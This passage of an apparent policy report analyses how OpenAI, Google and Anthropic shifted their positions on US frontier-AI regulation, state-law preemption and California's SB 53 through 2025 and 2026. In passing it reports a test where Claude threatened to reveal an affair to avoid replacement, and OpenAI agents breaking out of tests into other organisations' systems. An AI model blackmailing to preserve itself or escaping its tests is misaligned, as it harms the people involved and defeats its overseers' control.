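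The delay is a real drawback, and Altman was right that users notice it. But his argument works only if the delayed models are safe, which is what a review is meant to find out. Waiting a few months for a harmless model is a small drawback if the same review stops one that can help make a biological weapon. Altman's case would have been stronger if he had argued either that such a model was unlikely or that reviewers would fail to recognise it.

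When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough for now, Altman said, "No, I think some policy is good." He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should be stricter where the risk is higher. When Senator John Hickenlooper asked about voluntary evaluations by independent experts, Altman called outside testers "a critical part" of OpenAI's process. He would also accept a single federal framework with a "light touch". Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether NIST needed to set standards, and the other three said yes. "I don't think we need it," Altman said. "It can be helpful." He wanted industry to work out the standards and government to adopt them afterwards.

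Altman's position still contradicts the one he took in 2023, when he proposed a licence, which is a form of prior approval. The closest he came to explaining the change was telling Schatz that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. He did not say that he objected only to heavy-handed licensing, or that it was too early for licences.

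### Anthropic's transparency proposal

In July 2025 Anthropic published *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, which turned Amodei's calls for openness into draft rules for the federal government, a state or an international body to adopt. The rules would cover only the largest developers. Anthropic suggested possible cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in research spending.

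Each developer would publish a "secure development framework", with sensitive details removed, explaining how it assesses and reduces the risk that its models help someone make weapons of mass destruction or act on their own in ways the developer did not intend. With each new model, it would also publish a system card summarizing the tests it ran and the precautions it took. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who exposed the lie. An attorney general could seek fines for serious violations after giving the company time to correct them.

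Anthropic's proposal punished companies much more directly for dishonesty than for dangerous conduct. A company with a poor safety plan could meet most of the requirements by describing the plan accurately and following it. Anthropic relied on journalists, customers and legislators to push for better precautions by comparing companies' precautions and questioning the weaker ones.

Anthropic's transparency proposal did not require independent audits or government tests, and it gave no official the power to stop a release. SB 1047, which Anthropic had cautiously favoured in 2024, had contained both audits and a ban on the most dangerous releases. The proposal also left out compulsory testing, which Anthropic had suggested in March that the government consider once it had evidence. Anthropic's reason was that testing methods change within months, so a detailed legal standard would soon be out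 of date. It presented transparency as an interim measure for the months or years that experts would need to agree on better measures.

That is a fair point about the state of the science. Anthropic also already published a framework and system cards, so the law would have required little new work from it. The proposal was mainly valuable because it would make voluntary promises hard to withdraw. A developer under commercial pressure can drop a safety policy it adopted by choice, but a legal duty to publish one and follow it would apply to Anthropic as much as to its competitors.

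### Europe and the rest of the world

Amodei called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. Hassabis argued there that rules for AI had to be international, because countries would otherwise compete to avoid them. A month later, OpenAI and Google both quoted Vance's summit speech with approval in their Action Plan submissions, and Google repeated his line about catching "lightning in a bottle".

Google's submission proposed international rules based on "home government" testing. A developer whose models had capabilities critical to national security would cooperate with its own government on narrow, rigorous assessments, and other countries would recognise the results instead of requiring their own tests. Google called this "test once, run everywhere". It also asked the US government to oppose foreign rules that required "duplicative pre-deployment testing" and to discourage other governments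 from restricting American AI companies.

There are good reasons to avoid repeating the same test in thirty countries. Some tests involve classified knowledge about weapons, and secrets are more likely to leak when more governments examine a model closely. But Google also wanted the American tests to be voluntary. If both parts of the plan had succeeded, a model could have been sold worldwide without any government having the right to require testing first. The plan also left Hassabis's problem unsolved, since a government has an incentive to be lenient with its own industry. The idea of a home government can also be awkward to apply, as with his own laboratory, which he runs from London but which has an American parent company.

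OpenAI's submission treated foreign safety rules as a matter of trade. Lehane asked American diplomats to represent the interests of American companies in "safety and security standards bodies" and to encourage other regulators to adopt "pro-growth" policies. His proposals for diplomacy included nothing like the international regulator that Altman had suggested to senators in 2023.

All three companies accepted stricter rules in Europe than they were asking for at home. From August 2025 the EU's AI Act placed legal duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and in July the European Commission published a code of practice on how to meet them. The code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security for the most capable models. Under the safety chapter, developers examine the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and decide beforehand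 what level of risk they will accept. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, tell it about serious incidents and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators.

OpenAI announced in July that it would sign the EU's AI code of practice, and Anthropic did the same later that month. Google also signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, worried that the AI Act and the code would slow AI development in Europe and might expose trade secrets. In March, Google had told the White House that disclosure rules of the kind the EU was considering "harm both security and innovation".

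Signing the code was optional, and Meta refused. The signatures are weak evidence of what the companies wanted, because the legal duties would apply to them anyway and the code was the simplest way to show compliance. They are better evidence of what the companies would tolerate. OpenAI and Google agreed to report to a European regulator on loss of control, among other risks, a few months after asking the US government to keep cooperation on safety voluntary.

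### How the requests changed in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners until the Commerce Department had tested it. Companies now faced a kind of prior approval under rules that officials were improvising. That gave them a commercial reason to want a regulator with a known procedure, regardless of their leaders' views on catastrophic risk.

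That month, Google published *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which called for a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO) that the industry would pay for and a federal agency would oversee. The existing bodies Google named as models included the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid; state bar associations; and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Such bodies write rules that bind their members, and the government can veto those rules.

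Under Google's plan, each frontier developer would publish a safety framework, and an independent auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the company would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and tested the model properly. Once experts had agreed on technical standards, auditors could examine the models themselves. Google also hoped that other countries would automatically accept models the FARO had verified, which applies the home-government idea to a new institution.

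In March 2025 Google wanted voluntary evaluations, but by June 2026 it was asking for a regulator with binding rules. It still disliked disclosure. Audit reports would go to the FARO in confidence, and only after the company had a chance to address the findings. Industry representatives would sit on the board. In the early years, an auditor would check a company's conduct against the company's own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework would have an easy audit.

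In July, Hassabis went further under his own name in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He too wanted a standards body funded mostly by the industry, modelled on FINRA. Developers would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, so that it could test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, attempts to get round safeguards, and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The requirement would cover foreign and open models but exempt less capable ones from start-ups and universities. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories, a power Google's plan lacked.

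Altman proposed something close to a compulsory test before release in 2023, then called the idea disastrous in 2025. Hassabis listed nearly the same dangers as he had in 2025 but proposed a very different remedy. Instead of waiting for countries to agree, he wanted the United States to start alone and other countries to build shared standards on its work. He told Axios that he hoped to have the body running "before year-end" and that the "noises" from the administration were "very positive". He also called that year's AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots", which helps to explain why he was now in a hurry, although he had told WIRED a year earlier that existing systems posed no existential risk.

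The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* suggested that the exemption for smaller developers avoids the charge of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. The exemption answers part of the charge, since established companies could not use the tests to burden a start-up with a modest model, but they would still supply most of the regulator's money and help design its first tests. Hassabis tried to address this by proposing that independent experts hold a majority on the board and that the regulator eventually write tests the laboratories could not see in advance. Much would depend on how soon it began writing those tests.

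Amodei had also moved towards compulsion. In 2025 he had wanted the law to require disclosure but had not asked for a veto over releases. By July 2026, Axios reported, he had called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models. This was a large step but the least surprising of the changes, because Anthropic had written in March 2025 that testing should become compulsory if the evidence justified it. Amodei's agency would be part of the government, whereas Google and Hassabis wanted a body that the industry paid for.

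OpenAI changed its position the most. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), released on 3 June, proposed a national framework based on the safety laws that states had begun to pass, with a stronger CAISI as the main federal institution. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane called this "reverse federalism" and hoped it would lead to a US-led global framework. In August the company asked California to add rules to its AI safety law. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's motive.

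On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do. OpenAI wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Eighteen months earlier, the same executive had asked for a purely voluntary partnership. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that OpenAI now wanted Congress to require common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, and monitoring for models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. OpenAI also asked for compulsory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment.

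Such a gate amounts to the prior approval that Altman rejected in his testimony only if a regulator, rather than the developer, decides whether a model has passed. In that case, OpenAI has returned to something like his 2023 position. Either way, the company had abandoned its November 2025 argument that ordinary regulation could not do much about superintelligence. In the meantime, OpenAI's own agents had broken out of their tests in several incidents and got into other organisations' systems. These incidents gave the company a reason to reconsider, but also a reputation to repair and an angry Congress to satisfy, so the timing fits a sincere change of mind about as well as a defensive one.

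On 29 September Trump signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no court can enforce it.

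Signing the accord was consistent with Anthropic's and Google's positions, since a company can keep a voluntary promise while it lobbies for a law. It was more awkward for OpenAI, which had declared voluntary commitments inadequate twenty days earlier. In March 2025, accepting an outside auditor would have been a concession from OpenAI or Google, but by September 2026 both companies, along with Amodei and Hassabis, had publicly asked for more than the White House wanted to impose.

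## Which companies wanted Congress to block state AI laws?

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration to override state laws on frontier models, and Anthropic did not. The companies' positions were closer than this suggests, because "preemption" can mean two different things. Congress can replace state laws with a federal rule, as it did for food labels and trucking in the 1990s. It can also override them without replacing them, which it had never really done before, according to the Obsolete newsletter article *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. A company that asks for preemption may want a national rule enough to give up state laws for it, or it may simply want the state laws gone. None of the three companies shared the view of many state officials and advocacy groups, who would rather leave states free to legislate.

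### What the companies asked for in March 2025

Preemption was the first proposal in OpenAI's Action Plan submission. Lehane proposed giving companies that joined his voluntary scheme "preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". He cited SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed less than six months earlier, as an example of such regulations. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

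He gave two main reasons. The first was that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year, and a patchwork of laws would slow American companies down. The second was that state laws would help China, because officials could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Neither reason fits the request very well. The 781 bills covered every kind of AI legislation, but OpenAI wanted relief only from rules on the security of frontier models. A federal law would also be easier to enforce against American companies, so the point about China counts against any binding rules, state or federal.

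OpenAI proposed letting the government test the companies' models in exchange for an exemption from state safety laws. Fortune (2025) pointed out that most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for this testing under Biden.

Google asked for "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models", which it called "properly a federal prerogative". It too nominally proposed an exchange, in which a "unified national framework" centred on national security would replace those laws. But the tests it proposed for frontier models were voluntary. If Congress had granted either company's request as written, a developer could have escaped state safety rules without coming under any new binding federal ones.

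Both companies mainly wanted to block state laws on frontier models, which came closest to addressing the catastrophic risks Altman and Hassabis were warning about. OpenAI had given a respectable reason for this, though, in its letter against SB 1047, which argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security.

Anthropic did not mention preemption or state AI laws in its submission, but that doesn't necessarily mean it opposed preemption. Microsoft did not mention preemption either, and by June a lobbyist was pressing on its behalf for a ban on state AI laws.

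Anthropic also belonged to TechNet, a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Google. On 11 March, five days after Anthropic sent its submission, TechNet (2025) asked the government for "a moratorium on state legislation" about the development of frontier models "until national standards are adopted". This was narrower than the ban House Republicans would soon propose, because it would have ended once the standards existed and TechNet wanted to leave states some room to regulate risky consumer products. But it would have stopped the states before the national standards were written, and Amodei objected to that order three months later. Anthropic was lending its name to an organisation that was asking for a moratorium, though this does not show that Anthropic wanted one.

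### The moratorium in Congress

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ban on state AI regulation into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", the budget bill that carried much of Trump's programme. The ban would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to develop or use and, in the House version, their criminal laws. The ban included no federal safety rule. The House passed the bill by a single vote.

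OpenAI, Google and TechNet had asked for much less than the moratorium. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that it would probably block, and 40 state attorneys general warned that it would cover laws against deceptive deepfakes, discriminatory rent-setting and automated phone scams. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the moratorium's main supporters in the House, had told a technology conference in February, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

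Republicans were using a budget procedure called reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. Everything in such a bill has to affect the federal budget, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to $500 million in new money for BEAD, a federal programme that pays for broadband in poorly served areas. In the later Senate text, a state that took any of the new money and then broke the moratorium would risk losing its share of the whole $42.5 billion programme. Many insiders expected the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, to reject the clause, but she allowed it.

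The threat would have put the most pressure on poor and rural states. Montana and New York were due to receive similar sums from BEAD, but the money equaled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's. Many of the states under the most pressure had Republican governments, and dozens of Republican governors and attorneys general opposed the moratorium.

Shortly before the vote, Cruz agreed on a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It cut the moratorium to five years and was meant to exempt state laws on child safety, sexual abuse imagery, and people's rights to their names and likenesses. It also said that these laws must not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a clause that would have given companies grounds to challenge them in court. Blackburn then opposed her own amendment, saying that the clause could let big technology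 companies keep exploiting children. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The margin makes preemption look more unpopular than it was. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez (2025) attributed the margin to careless drafting and the awkward changes needed to fit the clause into a budget bill, not to general hostility to blocking state laws. Her caution is persuasive because she was writing for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that had fought the moratorium and had reason to claim a bigger victory.

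### What Amodei proposed instead

On 5 June, while the Senate was considering the moratorium, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times article. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he found its supporters' motives understandable, since inconsistent state laws could be burdensome and might make it harder to compete with China. He objected mainly because he thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". If Congress stopped the states without a plan of its own, he wrote, the country would have "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

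Amodei cited the test in which Claude threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being replaced as evidence that the risks were already appearing. He wanted the White House and Congress to agree on a transparency standard instead of a moratorium, and Anthropic turned that proposal into draft rules the following month. He argued that Congress would also learn from companies' disclosures whether it needed to do more.

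Amodei opposed the moratorium but was willing to accept preemption on these terms. He suggested that states pass their own transparency laws in the meantime, which a national standard could then supersede. Anthropic repeated the condition in July, in its response to the White House's AI Action Plan. It shared the administration's concern about a patchwork of state laws and ideally wanted "a single national standard", but it opposed blocking state laws on powerful AI "if the federal government fails to act". Unlike OpenAI and Google, Anthropic wanted a federal rule that was binding on developers in exchange for preemption.

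If Congress passed only a disclosure rule and let it override all state AI laws, states could still lose the ability to require independent audits or stop a dangerous release. Amodei did not want state laws to go that far. He wanted them to be "narrowly focused on transparency", so he was defending them mainly as a stopgap.

Of the three leaders, only Amodei made this argument about time in public, but it also applies to Altman's and Hassabis's forecasts. A ten-year moratorium would have lasted until 2035. Altman expected AGI before January 2029, and Hassabis expected it within five to ten years. By their own estimates, the ban would probably still have been in force when the systems they worried about arrived.

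### Open and quiet lobbying

Meta's part in the campaign was the most visible. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta had backed with tens of millions of dollars, told Punchbowl News that it was spending seven figures on ads supporting the moratorium. Obsolete cites a Financial Times report that a lobbyist acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was pushing for the moratorium. This is the best evidence that Google went beyond its March request, but it is second-hand and does not show what Google told the lobbyist to ask for.

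OpenAI spoke more openly but less specifically. Lehane posted in favour of preemption on LinkedIn in late June. Around the same time, an interviewer asked Altman about it at a live recording of the podcast *Hard Fork*, and he said that "a patchwork across the states would probably be a real mess". He still wanted some regulation, preferably flexible rules aimed at risky capabilities. But he had become disillusioned with policymakers' ability to keep up, and thought a rule that took years to write might be obsolete by the time it arrived. This is an odd reason to prefer Congress to the states, which were moving much faster. Unlike Amodei, neither man publicly objected to a ten-year ban with nothing in its place, but they didn't endorse one in these remarks.

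A technology lobbyist told Obsolete anonymously that he or she thought all the big companies wanted the moratorium but feared that asking for it would look greedy. The lobbyist gave most of the credit to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents, also speaking anonymously to Obsolete, called the lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft "pretty tame" and believed the clause had got much further than the companies imagined. The lobbyist's claim is hard to believe of Anthropic, given Amodei's article. It is more plausible of OpenAI and Google, since both had asked for preemption in writing and could benefit from a broader ban without having to defend it.

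### From the defence bill to an executive order

In its July 2025 Action Plan, the White House took a softer position than the House. It recommended withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome" AI rules, while respecting the states' right to legislate. The Institute for Law & AI, which studies AI policy, welcomed this as a retreat from the "maximalist position of the moratorium".

Cruz tried again in September, including preemption in a legislative framework for AI, along with a bill that would let AI companies have federal rules suspended if the rules held them back. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* names Meta, Microsoft and TechNet, but not Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. An organisation could support the framework without supporting every part of it, so the list is only a rough guide to who wanted preemption. Still,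 this was the second plan to block state laws that TechNet had endorsed within a year, and Anthropic itself had signed neither.

On 17 November, news broke that House Republican leaders were thinking of adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Trump wrote on social media the next day that overregulation by the states threatened investment in AI. Congress did not enact preemption, and on 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365 instead.

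Trump's order required the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving BEAD money meant for purposes other than building networks. Cruz had tried to use the same broadband programme against state AI laws, but senators refused five months before the order.

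The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when its powers override state laws. NetChoice, a trade association that supported the plan, quotes the order as targeting laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The theory is that a state that makes a company change truthful answers is making it deceive its customers, which federal law already forbids. This would do little against a frontier safety law, because a developer can publish a safety plan and report accidents without changing its model's answers.

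Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. OpenAI had conceded much the same in its March footnote. The order could make states hesitant to pass or enforce AI laws, but it could not give companies the legal certainty they had asked for.

### Preemption in 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC asked for comments on a draft policy under which federal rules would override a law such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. By then, Colorado had replaced its 2024 law with a lighter one based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing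 requirements. Federal pressure may therefore have had some effect on the states without Congress passing anything.

On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that would block state laws on how developers build AI models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the ban (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). States could still regulate how people use AI, and their general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws would remain in force. California would lose its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, as well as parts of its law on labelling AI-generated content. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

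The drafters then split the draft into separate bills. The bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. These developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency, audits or incident reporting.

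By autumn 2026, OpenAI, Google and Amodei had each asked for binding federal rules on frontier models, though for less capable AI, Google opposed new federal rules that duplicated or conflicted with existing law. Any of their plans, if enacted, would meet the condition Amodei set for preemption in June 2025. OpenAI's and Google's March 2025 requests for preemption did not meet it.

On 19 November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in that month's elections, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption". The federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

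If federal law set only a floor, California could still add its own duties, so companies would not get the uniformity they have asked for since 2024. Google's March 2025 call for a "unified national framework" suggests that it wanted a ceiling, a federal rule that no state could exceed. Amodei's offer to let a national standard supersede state laws also suggests a ceiling. A company that worried more about having no safety rules than about having fifty sets of them could accept a floor more easily, so a proposed floor would test Anthropic's priorities as well as its competitors'.

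### The case for a single national rule

A developer trains a frontier model once and then sells it everywhere. If California makes the developer change how it trains or tests that model, people in Texas get the changed model too, although they can't vote in California. The most serious dangers also cross state lines, and the federal government has the classified knowledge needed to test for them. Kevin Frazier told a House Judiciary hearing in 2025 that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models because the threats are to national security and economic stability (*Kevin Frazier Testimony*).

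Many defenders of state power agree that the federal government should handle some AI risks. The National Governors Association wants Washington to oversee risks "of national and international scope" and states to govern how AI is used in fields they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, would also leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

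The argument from cost is weaker. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The same analysis found that states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 but enacted only 131. A count of proposed bills, such as OpenAI's 781, is therefore much higher than the number of laws a company will have to follow.

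State AI laws that contradict one another are also hard to find. When Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for examples, one pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. Despite such differences, a company can usually comply by following the strictest law. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, later gave the better example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they would need to do it. Those laws have little to do with frontier models, though.

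The best reply to the case for a national rule is that Congress may never pass one. It has debated a general privacy law for years without enacting it, and Alvarez writes that companies that complain about the patchwork of state laws have often opposed the privacy bills that would have replaced it. State laws also give Congress something to work from. Trahan's office expected the June 2026 draft to turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. The House's moratorium would have prevented those states from enforcing such laws, leaving Congress with much less experience to draw on.

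The federal government may still be better placed to regulate frontier models, but this reply is a strong reason to keep state laws in force until a federal one is ready. Anthropic held that position in 2025, while OpenAI and Google did not. Butler proposes that Congress, once it does act, match the strongest state protections and let the courts resolve direct conflicts under ordinary preemption law. Industry would lose some uniformity, but states could still respond to new dangers. Fiefia objected even to a three-year block on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and the forecasts of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis make that objection hard to dismiss.

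## How did the companies treat the California and New York safety bills?

While Congress debated whether to block state AI laws, California and New York passed the first two American laws aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. Each company had to decide whether to support the bills, oppose them or stay quiet. Because the bills contained specific definitions and fines, supporting them was harder than favouring a national standard that nobody had drafted.

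### What SB 53 requires

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts how California should regulate frontier models. They reported in June 2025, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, drew on their recommendations for his new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. SB 1047 used the same threshold. The main duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all qualify. A smaller company that crosses the computing threshold must report serious incidents but has to publish little more than a model's release date, languages,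 intended uses and restrictions.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. This definition covers most of what Amodei, Altman and Hassabis said they feared. It excludes the third scenario Altman described to the bankers in July, in which society slowly comes to depend on AI it can't understand, because that would not happen in a single incident.

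Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The law sets no standard for any of these, so a weak framework is legal if the company describes it honestly. But the company must follow its framework, and the state can fine it for failing to. The company can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so openly withdrawing a safety promise risks embarrassment but not a fine.

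A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and say how much outsiders took part in them. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This reporting on internal use is one of the more useful provisions, because a company may use its most capable model for months before anyone outside hears of it.

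Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the narrow definition of such an incident, the theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts only if someone is hurt or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

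The whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They can take their concerns to the state Attorney General or a federal authority, and large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The law also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the Attorney General can seek the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation, but these employees can sue a developer that breaches the whistleblower protections.

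### How SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047

SB 53 lacks SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, its yearly audits and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving a $100 million model. That maximum is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

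Legislators weakened SB 53 through concessions to opponents after the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first approved it, according to the committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million, made the assessments of internally used models confidential, and removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions. As the committee noted, this last change denies the new protections to auditors and "red-teamers" (outsiders who attack a model to find its flaws), who may well be the first to see a problem.

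Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* said that without audits, catching a company that broke its own rules would depend "almost entirely on someone inside choosing to speak up". The newsletter also said the law is stronger than it looks, because a published safety policy gives courts evidence of what reasonable care means in the industry. Somebody harmed by a model could cite that policy in a lawsuit, even though SB 53 itself creates no liability for the harm.

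### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, after legislators had removed the audits and cut the fines. In its letter of support, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic wrote that it would prefer a federal law but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Amodei had made the same argument against the moratorium in June, when he suggested that states pass transparency laws in the meantime.

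Anthropic's second argument was that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back on their safety practices to keep up with rivals. It wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had adopted practices similar to its own. This is a sound reason for a cautious company to want a law, and it would also appeal to a company that only wanted its competitors to bear the same costs.

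In the letter, Anthropic was more critical of SB 1047 than it had been a year earlier. In August 2024 the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Now it praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". No amendment to SB 1047 between the two letters explains the difference. Anthropic may have become more sceptical of such mandates, or it may have found it useful to criticise the vetoed bill to help SB 53.

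SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, resembled the transparency proposal the company had published in July but went slightly further. The law requires incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and it omits the period Anthropic had proposed for companies to correct a violation before being fined.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

Four weeks before Anthropic's endorsement, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they signed the EU's code of practice or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had said it would sign the European code and already had an agreement with CAISI, the federal testing centre, so under its own proposal it could have satisfied California's rules without doing anything more.

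Lehane argued that federal and European bodies could run tests that a state could not, particularly tests that need secret information. He also repeated his argument from March that state laws would help China. He warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", referring to a state law that many Californians blame for slow and expensive construction. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) imagined a Space Race in which state-by-state rules had delayed work on transistors.

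The complaint about duplication has merit, because the European code covers much the same dangers as SB 53 and in places goes further, requiring outside evaluators in many cases. A company that followed the code would already be doing most of what California wanted. But Lehane proposed that California accept a company's signature, and a company can sign the code without following it. Critics of the letter pointed out that California could not have checked whether a company was complying with the code, or punished one that wasn't. CAISI could not have done this either, because it is not a regulator and a company can leave a voluntary testing agreement. Californians might also have seen less, because SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety documents, while the code requires it only where necessary.

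*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique of the letter, called the proposal "regulatory arbitrage", an attempt to choose whichever regulator asks for least. Miles Brundage, who used to run OpenAI's policy research, publicly called the letter misleading. Lehane had asked Newsom to exempt small developers from state rules and warned of a "liability regime" that could drive start-ups out of California. The bill then before the legislature applied its main duties only to companies with more than $100 million in revenue, and it no longer made developers liable for harm their models caused.

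Lehane's letter never named SB 53, as Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53* noted, so it made no false statement about the bill. This is a weak defence, because SB 53 was the most prominent frontier safety bill in Sacramento and the governor's staff would naturally have taken the letter to be about it. Anyone who learned about SB 53 from the letter would have thought the bill threatened start-ups.

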